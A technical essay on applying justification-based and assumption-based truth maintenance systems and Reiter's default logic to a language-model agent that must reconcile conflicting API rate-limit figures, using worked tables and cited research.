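Relabelling can't resolve a clash between two beliefs that both have valid reasons. The reasoner reports the clash by adding a contradiction node with the clashing beliefs on its in-list. When that node becomes IN, the system starts dependency-directed backtracking, a method Stallman and Sussman had introduced for circuit analysis.

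For the rate-limit agent, the contradiction node has "the standard limit is 100" and "the standard limit is 60" on its in-list. The system traces the justifications back from that node and collects the assumptions it finds. Both figures are assumptions, the first based on the model's recall and the second on the documentation page. The premises beneath them are not in doubt, because the model did recall 100 and the page does give 60. The system does not collect "the account is standard", because neither figure depends on it.

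The system then creates a node called a nogood, which records that the two assumptions cannot hold together. Doyle justified this node with a conditional proof, which supports a node as long as one belief would follow from certain others. A contradiction would follow if both limits held, and that remains true after the agent has stopped believing one of them. If the nogood instead had an ordinary support list with both limits on its in-list, it would go OUT as soon as the agent gave up either one, and the agent would lose the record just when it needed it.

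Finally, the system picks one of the assumptions as the culprit and makes it OUT by justifying a node on the culprit's out-list. If the culprit is the recalled figure, "the recalled figure is wrong" becomes IN, with a justification whose in-list contains the nogood and "the standard limit is 60". Relabelling then makes "the standard limit is 100" OUT, along with any belief that depended on it and has no other support.

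Because of that in-list, the agent rejects 100 only while it believes 60. If it later learns that the documentation page was out of date, "The standard limit is 60" goes OUT, the case against the recalled figure fails, and the system restores 100 without another call to the model. The record contains the reason the conclusion reversed again.

### Counting the states visited

Chronological backtracking, the older method of always undoing the most recent choice, can waste a great deal of work. Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* gives the example of a program that colours a map of the United States so that neighbouring states differ. The program colours the states along the Mississippi, then several western states ending with Arizona, then the whole East. When it returns to the West, it can't colour Nevada, even after trying new colours for New Mexico and Utah. It then tries a new colour for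 New York, which can't help because the states already coloured along the river separate New York from Nevada. It is likely to try every colouring of the East before it reconsiders Arizona.

De Kleer's toy problem is small enough to count in full. Stripped of the slow arithmetic that hides its structure from the program, it asks for values of 0 or 1 for x, y and z such that x differs from y and y differs from z. Chronological backtracking tries all eight combinations. A program that records nogoods tries five:

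| x, y, z | Result | Program that records nogoods |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Fails: x = y and y = z | Tries it, then rules out x = 0 with y = 0, and y = 0 with z = 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Fails: x = y | Skips it |
| 0, 1, 0 | Solution | Tries it |
| 0, 1, 1 | Fails: y = z | Tries it, then rules out y = 1 with z = 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Fails: y = z | Skips it |
| 1, 0, 1 | Solution | Tries it |
| 1, 1, 0 | Fails: x = y | Tries it, then rules out x = 1 with y = 1 |
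| 1, 1, 1 | Fails: x = y and y = z | Skips it |

The saving in slow arithmetic is larger, because the program can also reuse earlier results. It does six slow computations, one for each value of each variable, while the chronological search does 14. However, the records do not correct a poor order of work. The program still chooses z before it compares x with y, so it tries the first combination even though x = 0 and y = 0 already rule it out.

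A nogood rules out more of the search when it contains fewer assumptions. *Non-Deterministic Lisp with Dependency-Directed Backtracking* (Zabih, McAllester and Chapman, 1987) shows a small search tree in which a nogood of two assumptions ruled out about a quarter of the tree. A nogood containing just one of them would have ruled out about half. But a nogood that omits an assumption behind the failure can rule out correct answers. In the same tree, a nogood that left out one of the two assumptions would exclude the only solution.

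An agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose the model's output lists sending all 90 requests at once as incompatible with a limit of 60, but omits that the limit applies only to a standard account. The resulting nogood would also stop the agent from sending the batch on an enterprise account, where it would fit.

Researchers disagreed about how useful dependency-directed backtracking was. McAllester knew of nobody who had shown its value in a search that already ordered its choices carefully and checked constraints as it went. Storage was also a concern, because the number of nogoods can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Ginsberg's method saves space by dropping any nogood that depends on a value the program has since changed.

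These objections concern searches through very large numbers of combinations. An agent checking a rate limit will encounter only a few contradictions, so storage is unlikely to be a problem, but each state it revisits may require several calls to a model and its tools.

Chronological backtracking would do worse than waste the agent's effort. The documentation's figure of 60 is the most recent belief in the clash, so the agent would discard the provider's own page and keep the figure it had recalled. A model that yields to the latest message makes the opposite choice. Both choices depend on the order of arrival, not on the evidence for each figure.

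### The rate-limit record

The table below shows the rate-limit agent's full record at three moments: after it recalls the limit, after it deals with the documentation page, and after it finds in its account settings that the account is enterprise. The numbers in the third and fourth columns refer to other rows. A dash under a label means the node does not exist yet.

| No. | Claim | Must be IN | Must be OUT | After recall | After documentation page | After account check |
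|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model recalled a limit of 100 | Premise | | IN | IN | IN |
| 2 | The recalled figure is wrong | 8 and 12 | | OUT | IN | IN |
| 3 | The standard limit is 100 | 1 | 2 | IN | OUT | OUT |
| 4 | The account is enterprise, with a limit of 200 | Premise, once checked | | OUT | OUT | IN |
| 5 | The account is standard | | 4 | IN | IN | OUT |
| 6 | The documentation page gives 60 | Premise | | – | IN | IN |
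| 7 | The documentation page is wrong | No reason yet | | – | OUT | OUT |
| 8 | The standard limit is 60 | 6 | 7 | – | IN | IN |
| 9 | The batch fits | 3 and 5, or 4 alone | | IN | OUT | IN |
| 10 | The batch does not fit | 5 and 8 | | – | IN | OUT |
| 11 | Contradiction | 3 and 8 | | – | OUT | OUT |
| 12 | Nogood: 3 and 8 cannot both hold | Conditional proof | | – | IN | IN |

After the recall, "the batch fits" is IN because the agent believes that the limit is 100 and that the account is standard, though it hasn't looked up either one.

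The column for the documentation page shows the labels after they have settled. Briefly before that, both limits were IN, as were "the batch fits", "the batch does not fit" and the contradiction. Backtracking then rejected the recalled figure. "The batch fits" and the contradiction went OUT because the only reason each had at that stage had failed.

When the agent checks its account, the model first reports that the account is enterprise. The system clears that node and its dependents, which are "the account is standard", "the batch fits" and "the batch does not fit". "The account is enterprise" becomes IN as a premise, so "the account is standard" goes OUT. "The batch does not fit" also goes OUT, because one of the two beliefs it needs is now OUT. "The batch fits" is still OUT, so the agent temporarily has no belief about whether the batch fits. The model then compares 90 with 200 and reports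 a new reason for "the batch fits", which makes it IN again.

A log of conclusions would show "fits", "does not fit", "fits", the same sequence that cycling would produce. The record of reasons distinguishes the two cases. "The standard limit is 100" is still OUT, and "the batch fits" is IN again for a reason that does not depend on it. "The standard limit is 60" is still IN, because the account check did not cast doubt on the documentation. If the agent moves to a standard account next month, it will not need to look up the limit again unless it suspects that the provider has changed it.

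Suppose the agent had found the cached page giving 100 instead of checking its account. The model would add the page as a second reason for "the standard limit is 100", with "the cached page is out of date" on the out-list. That belief would become IN, and so would the contradiction, because its justification is already recorded and the model would not have to detect it again. But the earlier decision covered only the recall, not the cached page, so the system would have to choose a culprit again. If it chose arbitrarily, it might reject the documentation, and the agent would go back to using 100.

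### What the system leaves to the model

A JTMS does not make inferences itself, so it cannot determine that 90 is more than 60 or that an enterprise limit makes the standard one irrelevant. If the model does not supply the inference that the batch fits on an enterprise account, "the batch fits" stays OUT after the account check.

The system also does not rank sources by reliability. It treats a figure from the provider's current documentation the same as an uncertain figure from the model's stored knowledge, as long as each has a valid justification. It can store a page's date as part of a claim, but it cannot use that date to give a newer page more weight.

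The most serious gap is how the system chooses a culprit. As Mason describes it, the choice is arbitrary, and the system may have to choose again if the same contradiction returns by another route. An unlucky choice can also lead the agent to act on an unfounded belief. Suppose the model had reported a contradiction between "the batch fits" and "the batch does not fit", instead of between the two limits. The trace would then reach "the account is standard", since both conclusions depend on it. If the system picked that assumption as the culprit, it would resolve the contradiction by supporting the node on its out-list, "the account is enterprise, with a limit of 200". The agent would then believe that it had an enterprise account because two figures for standard accounts disagreed. If the model had already noted that the batch fits on an enterprise account, the agent would send all 90 requests.

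The model can avoid this error by reporting the clash as narrowly as possible, so that the trace picks up only the beliefs that conflict. A developer can also write a preference into the justifications. Doyle gave a pattern for ordered choices, in which the program adopts a later option only when it has reasons to reject all the earlier ones. For example, the agent could adopt the recalled figure only after rejecting the one in the documentation. The pattern enforces an order that somebody has already chosen, and choosing a good order requires principles that the system does not contain.

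A JTMS holds only one set of beliefs at a time, so a program that compares two possibilities has to relabel beliefs whenever it switches between them. This was one of de Kleer's objections.

### How the record differs from a chat log

Most agents already keep a log of their messages and tool results. This log would contain nearly everything in the table, including the recalled figure, the documentation page, the account settings and each conclusion about the batch, but not the in-lists and out-lists. To find out which conclusions depended on the figure of 100, the model would have to reread the messages and infer the connections, and it might infer different ones each time.

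A log lists events in time order, which is often a poor guide to what depends on what. Between recalling the limit and concluding that the batch fits, the agent might have read three unrelated files. Doyle wanted the reasons for a fact to include only the facts used to derive it, regardless of when the program performed each step. In a record kept this way, the three files are not among the reasons for "the batch fits", so a change to one of them does not trigger a recheck.

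Withdrawn claims are also hard to track in a log. The entry "the standard limit is 100" looks the same after the agent has rejected it as it did before. A later message may correct it, but the model has to find that message and connect the two. The JTMS labels the rejected claim OUT and records the reason for the label. The system can then leave rejected claims out of the model's input or include them with the reason attached.

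When a user asks why the agent split the batch, the JTMS can list its chain of reasons: the batch does not fit because the account is standard and the standard limit is 60, and the limit is 60 because the documentation page gives that figure. A model that answers from the log writes a new explanation, which may be plausible but not match the reasons the agent recorded when it acted. Doyle counted automatic explanations among the main benefits of recording justifications, alongside consistency and faster search.

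The log preserves details that the nodes omit, such as the exact wording of the page and the model's remarks while reading it. A developer needs these to check whether a justification is accurate, because the system accepts whatever the model reports. If each node stores the original message's position in the log, the developer can trace a doubtful belief back to the text behind it.

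## Keeping rival conclusions side by side

When the rate-limit agent reports that 100 and 60 clash, a JTMS has to reject one of them immediately. De Kleer thought this overzealous. A contradiction between two beliefs means that no conclusion should rest on both, but a program can still usefully work out what follows from each. Returning to the rejected value was also awkward, because the only direct way to change an assumption in such a system was to introduce a contradiction, which then stayed in the record.

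De Kleer's alternative, the assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), stores each claim with the combinations of assumptions under which it would hold, and does not maintain a current set of beliefs. The agent can therefore keep both "the batch fits" and "the batch does not fit", each with its conditions, and put off choosing between them until it has to act.

### Environments, labels and nogoods

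An assumption in an ATMS is a decision to take something for granted, and de Kleer kept it separate from the claim it supports. "The standard limit is 100" is a claim, and the decision to trust the model's recall is an assumption behind it. The separation helps here because the cached page supports the same claim through a different assumption. The agent needs five:

| Assumption | Meaning | Claim it supports |
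|---|---|---|
| R | The recalled figure is current | The standard limit is 100 |
| P | The documentation page is current | The standard limit is 60 |
| C | The cached page is current | The standard limit is 100 |
| S | The account is standard | The standard limit applies |
| E | The account is enterprise | A limit of 200 applies |

An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {R, S}. A claim holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the justifications the model has reported. If a contradiction follows, the environment is a nogood, and so is any larger environment that contains it. The agent starts with three nogoods, which are {R, P} and {P, C}, because the standard limit cannot be both 100 and 60, and {S, E}, because an account has only one type. A context is a consistent environment together with everything that follows from it.

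A claim's label lists the environments that support it, in the shortest form that loses no information. The label for "the batch fits" is {R, S}, {C, S}, {E}, and the label for "the batch does not fit" is {P, S}. De Kleer required every label to have four properties. For each property, the last column below gives a mistake that would violate it in the label for "the batch fits".

| Property | Condition | Mistake that would break it |
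|---|---|---|
| Sound | The claim follows from every environment listed | Listing {R} alone, although the limit of 100 applies only to a standard account |
| Consistent | No environment listed is a nogood | Keeping {R, S} after the agent has ruled out R |
| Complete | Every consistent environment in which the claim holds contains one that is listed | Leaving out {C, S}, so that the claim seems to fail when only the cached page supports it |
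| Minimal | No environment listed contains another | Adding {R, C, S}, which already contains {R, S} |

Together, these properties make it possible to check whether a claim holds by comparing sets. A claim n holds in a consistent environment X exactly when L ⊆ X for some environment L in the label of n.

A claim holds in every context if its label contains the empty set { }, as a premise's does, and in no known context if its label has no environments. De Kleer called a claim "in" if it has at least one environment, which is a weaker condition than being IN in a JTMS. Here "fits" and "does not fit" are both "in", although the agent has not committed to either.

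### Computing a label

When the model sends the ATMS a justification, the ATMS takes one environment from each antecedent's label and merges them, repeating this for every possible combination. It then discards the nogoods and any set that contains a smaller one. De Kleer's example derives y = 0 from x + y = 1 and x = 1, with assumptions numbered 1 to 5. The first equation's label consists of {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, the second's consists of {1, 3} and {4, 5}, and {1, 2, 5} is a nogood.

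| From x + y = 1 | From x = 1 | Merged set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | Kept |
| {1, 2} | {4, 5} | {1, 2, 4, 5} | Removed: contains the nogood {1, 2, 5} |
| {2, 3, 4} | {1, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | Removed: contains {1, 2, 3} |
| {2, 3, 4} | {4, 5} | {2, 3, 4, 5} | Kept |

If the claim already had a label from other justifications, the system adds the new environments to it and prunes again. When a claim's label changes, the system updates the labels of the claims that depend on it, and so on. If the justification leads to a contradiction, the merged sets become nogoods, and the system deletes from every label any environment that contains a nogood. The process must end because the number of assumptions is finite.

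For the rate-limit agent, the labels develop like this:

| Claim | After recall | After documentation page | After cached page | After considering an enterprise account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard limit is 100 | {R} | {R} | {R}, {C} | {R}, {C} |
| The standard limit is 60 | – | {P} | {P} | {P} |
| The batch fits | {R, S} | {R, S} | {R, S}, {C, S} | {R, S}, {C, S}, {E} |
| The batch does not fit | – | {P, S} | {P, S} | {P, S} |
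| Contradiction (nogoods) | – | {R, P} | {R, P}, {P, C} | {R, P}, {P, C}, {S, E} |

The documentation page adds a conclusion and a nogood. The system withdraws nothing, and "the batch fits" keeps its label. When the cached page arrives, the model supplies only the fact that the page gives 100. The system derives {C, S} and the nogood {P, C} from justifications it already has.

The final labels would be the same if the agent had read the cached page first. De Kleer stressed that labels do not depend on the order in which assumptions and justifications arrive, which is an advantage for a model that tends to adopt whatever it read last. But order independence protects only the record, and a model that yields to the latest message can still report a bad justification.

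A clash that the model reports too broadly also does less harm in an ATMS. In a JTMS, a contradiction between "fits" and "does not fit" could lead the agent to believe, for no good reason, that it had an enterprise account. An ATMS merges the two labels and gets {R, P, S}, {P, C, S} and {P, S, E}. All three contain nogoods already on record, so nothing changes. If the model had never reported the clash between the two limits, the ATMS would store the broader nogoods and rule out too little, accepting {R, P, E} as consistent, for example. But it would not adopt a belief about the account.

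Circular support needs no special check either. If the agent derives "6,000 an hour" from "100 a minute" and then the reverse, both claims carry the label {R}, because the reverse derivation adds no new environment. Once the agent rules out R, the system deletes {R} from both.

### The contexts in the example

Five assumptions make 2⁵ = 32 environments. The nogoods allow five combinations of R, P and C (none, R, P, C, or R with C) and three combinations of S and E (neither, S, or E), so 15 environments are consistent. "The batch fits" holds in eight of them and "the batch does not fit" in one. In the other six, such as {P} or {S}, neither conclusion holds.

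Four of the 15 are maximal, meaning that adding any other assumption would produce a contradiction:

| Maximal environment | Limit that applies | Batch of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| {R, C, S} | 100 | Fits |
| {R, C, E} | 200 | Fits |
| {P, S} | 60 | Does not fit |
| {P, E} | 200 | Fits |

The three-to-one count doesn't show which conclusion is more likely. The number of environments depends on how the developer divided up the assumptions, and {P, S} may well be more likely than the other three combined. {R, S} and {C, S} also may not be independent support for "the batch fits". The table leaves out the possibility that all three sources are out of date and the limit is now something else. The smaller environment {S} allows for that, but supports no conclusion about the batch.

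### Changing context

The agent checks which labels contain a subset of {P, S} to find out what it would believe for a standard account if the documentation were current. It does the same with {R, C, S} to find the rival conclusion. Neither check changes a label or requires a call to the model. A JTMS would have to relabel each time the agent switched between the two sets, and de Kleer noted that a claim might flip between IN and OUT many times before the backtracking settled.

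The saving applies only to inferences the model has already made. If the model had never worked out that 90 requests fit within a limit of 200, {E} would be missing from the label of "the batch fits", and the system would find no support for that conclusion in {P, E}. A label is complete only with respect to the recorded justifications, so it can omit support that a good reasoner could derive. De Kleer described a related problem in JTMS-based programs, which often stopped work as soon as they hit a contradiction. When such a program later returned to some of the same assumptions, it either missed the inferences it had not reached or ran all its rules again. An ATMS lets the program continue with whichever assumptions are still consistent, so it misses fewer inferences.

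### Finding the most useful query

Laying out the rival conclusions lets the agent look for a query that separates them. Suppose it checks its account settings. If the account is enterprise, only {R, C, E} and {P, E} remain. The batch of 90 requests fits in both, so the agent can send it without knowing which page is right. If the account is standard, {R, C, S} and {P, S} remain, and the agent still has to find out whether the documentation is current.

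The agent could instead start by checking the date of the documentation page. If the page is out of date and the recalled and cached figure stands, the batch fits on either kind of account. If the page is current, the answer depends on the account, so the agent needs a second query. Starting with the account avoids a second query only if the account is enterprise. With a 10% chance that the account is enterprise and a 20% chance that the documentation is out of date, starting with the account takes 1.9 queries on average and starting with the date takes 1.8. The account settings may still be the better place to start, because they give a definite answer and many web pages carry no date.

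By contrast, fetching the cached page again would achieve little. If the agent learned that the copy was years old, it would remove {C, S} from the label of "the batch fits", but {R, S} would still support that conclusion.

Diagnosis programs already choose their queries in this way. The General Diagnostic Engine, which de Kleer and Brian Williams published in 1987, treats the claim that each part of a device works as an assumption, and picks the measurement that best separates the remaining explanations of a fault. *Interactively Diagnosing Errors in a Semantic Parser* (Nakos and Forbus, 2024) applied the method to a program that interprets English sentences using hand-written rules. Given "Bob ate the wedge", the system asked the user whether "wedge" meant a golf club or a shape. The user answered "none", and the system concluded that its list of meanings was incomplete. The missing meaning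 was a type of sandwich. The work was still in progress and the test sentences were synthetic, but the exchange shows that a well-chosen question can also expose a possibility nobody had listed.

If the agent confirms that the documentation page is current, "the standard limit is 60" holds in the empty environment, and the nogoods {R, P} and {P, C} shrink to {R} and {C}. The label of "the batch fits" drops to {E}, and the label of "the batch does not fit" becomes {S}, so whether the batch fits now depends only on the account.

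### Choosing a context to act in

An agent cannot both send the batch and split it, so it must eventually pick a context or find an action that works in several. The ATMS does not make this choice, and its labels don't show how likely an assumption is or how harmful a mistake would be.

One way to choose is to rank the assumptions by reliability. In *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, a restatement of a 1992 paper, Roos (2024) starts with the most reliable premise and works down the ranking, adding each premise that is consistent with those already chosen. If the agent ranks P above R and C, and S above E, it ends up with {P, S} and splits the batch. If it cannot rank S against E, the procedure yields both {P, S} and {P, E}, and the agent accepts only what follows from both. It then believes that the standard limit is 60 but has no view on whether the batch fits.

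*Belief Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that attaches a confidence to each of several candidate conclusions and returns all of them when the agent looks something up. The confidences would help the rate-limit agent decide which query to try first. But confidences alone would not show that both conclusions about the batch depend on the account type, which is the reason to check the account.

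A more cautious rule for actions that are hard to undo is to take them only if they are acceptable in every context still open. He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, built such a rule into a safety layer for agents that repair cloud systems. In their main example, the primary server of a three-server database stops answering. Promoting a backup restores service if the primary has crashed, but leaves the database with two primaries if a network fault has merely cut it off. The safety layer keeps each possible fault open until enough independent monitoring sources rule it out, and it permits a change only if it is safe under every remaining fault. If no change qualifies, the layer runs a read-only check or passes the case to a human operator.

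The agent has to consider all the remaining faults together. In an example from He and Yu, three faults have the safe actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two of these faults share a safe action, but no action is safe for all three.

In the tests, the safety layer let through no unsafe change as long as its assumptions held, including the assumption that the operators' list of possible faults contained the real one. The researchers labelled the benchmark cases themselves. In their early pilot of 40 cases, strict checking stopped every unsafe action, but it also stopped all 19 repairs that should have gone ahead, and the agents ran no diagnostic checks to resolve the doubt.

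Under this rule, the rate-limit agent would check the account before sending all 90 requests, because in {P, S} the provider would refuse 30 of them. If the deadline left no time to check, the agent would have to weigh 30 refused requests against a late batch, and the labels would not help it decide.

### How labels grow

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, but an ATMS doesn't list them all. De Kleer judged the method practical even with about 1,000 assumptions, because labels hold only minimal environments and most contradictions involve small sets of assumptions, each of which rules out a large part of the space. He argued that only a cleverly built problem would force the system to go through every environment.

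Labels can still grow quickly when a conclusion has many antecedents and each antecedent has alternative support. Suppose an agent confirms every fact with a second source, and its plan for moving a company to a new API relies on ten facts. Either source is enough to support a fact, so the plan holds for every way of choosing one source per fact, and its label can contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. With 20 facts, it can contain more than a million.

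In *CATMS*, DeCoste and Collins (1991) responded by compressing labels. Their system can turn a derived claim into an assumption, so that later labels contain the claim instead of all the ways to support it. If the ten facts become assumptions F₁ to F₁₀, the plan's label has one environment, {F₁, …, F₁₀}. Queries then take more work, because the system has to work out which of the ten facts a given set of trusted sources implies before it can test whether the plan holds. It is also harder to tell from the plan's label which sources matter.

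DeCoste and Collins compared their system, which compresses labels, with de Kleer's on a program that reasons about physical mechanisms. For a mechanical linkage, the average label shrank from 9.91 environments to 1.46, and the running time fell from 479.9 seconds to 244.4. For a simpler problem with liquid flowing between two containers, the time fell only from 36.4 seconds to 33.5. Compression does not help a program that needs to list every combination, since the list can be exponentially long. But Nakos and Forbus, who needed to ask one good question at a time, found compression crucial for making their system respond in real time.

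### Focusing and limits

Besides producing large labels, early ATMS-based programs drew too many conclusions, as Forbus and de Kleer (1988) pointed out in *Focusing the ATMS*. The programs ran every rule whose conditions could hold together under some consistent set of assumptions. In their example, a chip designer switches from one material to another. The old design is now irrelevant but still consistent, so the program keeps elaborating both designs.

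Their remedy was to have the reasoner specify a focus environment, the set of assumptions it is currently working under, and run a rule only when its conditions follow from that set. When they added irrelevant assumptions to simple logic problems, the focused program ran no extra rules, while the unfocused ones did. The system still updated all labels, including those irrelevant to the focus. Later designs restricted these updates too, but their labels are complete only within the focus.

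Focusing matters more for a language-model agent than it did for these programs, because drawing a conclusion may take a model call. While the rate-limit agent works under {P, S}, it has no reason to plan for a limit of 200. If it learns that the account is enterprise, it can change the focus and plan for that limit then.

A developer can also cap the size of the labels. He and Yu allow at most 64 basic observations, six observations behind each derivation, and 64 environments in a label. The first limit lets an environment fit into one 64-bit number, with one bit for each observation, which makes the subset test very fast. When the system reaches a cap, it treats the missing support as unproven and keeps any fault it could not rule out, so a cap can block a safe repair but does not make an unsafe one look safe.

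The same policy could mislead an agent that uses labels to find alternative support. If the cap had removed {C, S} from the label of "the batch fits" and the agent then ruled out the recall, it would seem to have no reason for the conclusion on a standard account, although the cached page still provided one. A capped label should be marked as incomplete, so that the agent searches for other reasons before giving up a conclusion.

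### When to use a JTMS or an ATMS

De Kleer matched the type of truth maintenance system to the number of answers a program needs. A justification-based system (JTMS) is designed to find one consistent set of beliefs, and finding several takes extra effort. An assumption-based system (ATMS) is designed to find every consistent set, so limiting it to a few takes extra effort.

| | JTMS | ATMS |
|---|---|---|
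| What it stores for a claim | One label, IN or OUT | The minimal environments that support it |
| A contradiction between two claims | Rejects an assumption behind one | Keeps both and bars their combination |
| Comparing two possibilities | Relabels for each | Subset tests |
| Reasons that cite a missing belief | Built in | Need an extension |
| Main cost | Relabelling and backtracking | Label growth |

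A JTMS is enough for most of an agent's beliefs. An agent editing a file needs one view of its contents, and when a test result changes that view, the agent should withdraw the old one and carry on. An ATMS is worth the overhead when a few uncertain assumptions decide between different actions, when a wrong action would have serious consequences, or when the agent can choose what to look up next. The rate-limit case meets these conditions on a small scale. With a JTMS and a rule ranking documentation above recall, the agent would have split the batch, and nothing would have prompted it to check its account.

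An agent could combine the two by keeping its general record in a JTMS and building a small ATMS around a particular dispute, treating everything outside the dispute as settled. Some recent systems use only parts of these designs. For instance, *AutoResearch* (2026) stores the sets of evidence sufficient to support each research claim, much like an ATMS label.

Mistaken reports from the model are a particular problem for an ATMS. If the model wrongly reports that two claims clash, the system deletes the affected environments from every label, and de Kleer warned that undoing a nogood could mean recomputing all the labels. The solution was to attach an extra assumption to any justification that might need withdrawing. If K stands for "the model was right about this clash", the nogood becomes {R, P, K}, and the agent can cancel it by ruling out K. This adds an assumption for every doubtful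 report, so a developer would probably reserve it for inferences the model seems likely to get wrong.

The basic ATMS also has no out-lists, so it can record that S and E exclude each other, but not that the agent should assume the account is standard unless it finds evidence otherwise. Any preference for the normal case has to come from outside the basic ATMS.

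## Writing rules that allow exceptions

A JTMS can use an out-list to record that the agent should assume its account is standard until it learns otherwise. But a procedure assigns the labels, and some networks have several acceptable labellings or none. Reiter's default logic defines the acceptable sets of beliefs without referring to a procedure, so a developer can work out in advance whether a set of rules supports one answer, several, or none.

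### Facts and defaults

A default theory consists of a set of facts, W, and a set of defaults, D. A default has the form α : β / γ. The agent can conclude γ if it believes α (the prerequisite) and if β (the justification) is consistent with everything it believes. A default can have several justifications, and it doesn't need a prerequisite.

"Justification" means something different here from what it means in a TMS, where it is a recorded reason for a belief. In default logic the agent needs no reason to believe β, as long as it cannot show that β is false. "Consistency condition" is a clearer name. The rule about the account has no prerequisite, and its consistency condition is the same as its conclusion:

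: the account is standard / the account is standard

A default whose consistency condition matches its conclusion in this way is called normal. The standard example is "Typically birds fly." Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, distinguished such rules from statistics. Even if most voters prefer Carter, it would be odd to assume that a particular voter does. Default logic does not represent percentages, so a developer who writes the account rule is deciding that a standard account is the normal case, whether 95% of customers have one or 55%.

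### Extensions as fixed points

An extension is a set of beliefs that the theory permits. It should contain the facts, everything that follows from them, the conclusion of every default that applies, and nothing else. This definition could be circular, because a default applies only if its condition is consistent with the final set, and the final set depends on which defaults apply.

Reiter dealt with this by testing a guess. Take any set of sentences S and use it only for the consistency checks. Then let Γ(S) be the smallest set that meets three requirements:

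1. It contains W.
2. It contains everything that follows logically from its own members.
3. For every default α : β / γ, if α is in Γ(S) and ¬β is not in S, then γ is in Γ(S).

A set E is an extension if it is a fixed point of Γ, meaning E = Γ(E). The lecture slides *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* give an equivalent test that is easier to do by hand. The test begins with a guess for E. It then builds a set from the facts by repeatedly adding logical consequences and the conclusions of defaults whose prerequisites are already in the set and whose conditions E does not contradict. If the resulting set is exactly E, then E is an extension. Because the process starts from the facts, it cannot produce beliefs that support only each other, which a JTMS must prevent separately.

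### Two pages and two extensions

Suppose the agent has read both pages about the standard limit. The facts are that the documentation page gives 60, that the cached page gives 100, and that the limit cannot be both. Two normal defaults tell the agent to trust each page:

| Default | Prerequisite | Consistency condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the documentation page | The documentation page gives 60 | The limit is 60 | The limit is 60 |
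| Trust the cached page | The cached page gives 100 | The limit is 100 | The limit is 100 |

There are four guesses to test:

| Guess about the limit | Defaults that apply | What the process builds | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | Both | 60 and 100, a contradiction | No |
| 60 | Documentation page | 60 | Yes |
| 100 | Cached page | 100 | Yes |
| Both 60 and 100 | Neither, since a contradictory set contains the negation of every condition | No belief | No |

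Each extension is a reasonable set of beliefs, and the theory gives no grounds for preferring either. If the agent starts afresh each turn and picks an extension at random, it will change its conclusion about half the time. This is cycling, since no new evidence has arrived, but it breaks none of the agent's rules. An extension describes what the agent may believe at one moment, and the logic does not require the next choice to match the last.

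The same pattern in a JTMS is an even loop. If each limit has the other on its out-list, the loop has two out-list links and two stable labellings. The JTMS keeps whichever labelling it reaches until a change forces it to relabel the nodes, so it is less likely to alternate than an agent that starts again each turn.

Default logic can also reproduce the contexts of an ATMS. If a developer turns the five assumptions in the earlier ATMS example into normal defaults without prerequisites, the theory has four extensions, which match the four maximal environments. Deleting the default for an enterprise account leaves two extensions, {R, C, S} and {P, S}. The agent assumes a standard account in both, but would drop that assumption if its settings showed an enterprise account.

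### Sceptical and credulous reasoning

A credulous reasoner accepts a claim if at least one extension contains it. Both "the limit is 60" and "the limit is 100" pass this test, but no extension contains both, so a credulous agent has to commit to one extension before it acts. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, so it reaches no conclusion about whether the batch of 90 fits and has none to reverse later.

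A sceptical agent can still act usefully. Both extensions imply that the limit is at least 60, provided the theory includes the arithmetic needed to derive this. The agent can therefore send 60 requests immediately and use the rest of the minute to find out whether it may send the other 30.

### Priorities among defaults

*Prioritized Autoepistemic Logic*, a paper on a closely related logic, describes scepticism as the safe way to handle conflicting defaults. The alternative is to specify which default takes priority. Sometimes the subject matter determines this. If accounts typically have a limit of 60 and enterprise accounts typically have a limit of 200, the enterprise rule should take priority because it covers a special case. The two pages have no such relationship, so somebody has to rank them.

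A program can apply the higher-ranked default first, much as Roos's procedure does with premises. Reiter and Criscuolo instead wrote the priority into the weaker rule. In one of their examples, full-time students are typically not employed, adults typically are, and John is both a student and an adult. They changed the condition of the rule about adults from "employed" to "employed and not a full-time student". The rule no longer applies to John, leaving only the extension in which he is not employed.

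For the rate limit, the developer could let the agent trust the cached page only if it is consistent to assume that the documentation gives no figure. This leaves one extension, with a limit of 60. But suppose the agent learns that the documentation page describes a different product, and the rule for that page allows for this exception. That rule stops applying, but the page still gives 60, so the rule for the cached page cannot apply either, and the agent has no belief about the limit. The developer would do better to make "the documentation page is discredited" a prerequisite for trusting the cached page, which resembles Doyle's pattern for ordered choices.

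Where neither default rule deserves priority, Reiter and Criscuolo added an exception to both. Their example was a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. With the exceptions added, there is one extension, and it includes neither the conclusion that he is a pacifist nor the conclusion that he is not. The same change to the page rules would stop the agent from alternating, but the agent would also lose the conclusion that the limit is at least 60, because neither page would support any conclusion.

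### A rule that defeats itself

Now suppose the agent has only the documentation page and a more cautious rule, "trust the page unless it is discredited":

the page gives 60 : the page is not discredited / the limit is 60

The developer also adds a sanity check. The provider's limits are normally generous, so a limit below 80 means the page is out of date. For this page, the check amounts to the fact "if the limit is 60, the page is discredited".

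This theory has no extension. If E contains "the limit is 60", it also contains "the page is discredited", which blocks the default. Nothing else in the theory supports 60, so the process does not rebuild E. If E does not contain "the limit is 60", nothing can support "the page is discredited". If E includes that claim anyway, it fails because the process never produces the claim. If E leaves the claim out, the default applies and the process adds the limit, which E does not contain.

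In a JTMS, "the limit is 60" has the page's figure on its in-list and "the page is discredited" on its out-list. "The page is discredited" has "the limit is 60" on its in-list. A program that corrects one label at a time goes through all four combinations and returns to the start:

| The limit is 60 | The page is discredited | Correction required |
|---|---|---|
| OUT | OUT | The page now supports 60, so the limit becomes IN |
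| IN | OUT | The limit discredits the page, so "discredited" becomes IN |
| IN | IN | The page no longer supports 60, so the limit becomes OUT |
| OUT | IN | Nothing discredits the page, so "discredited" becomes OUT |

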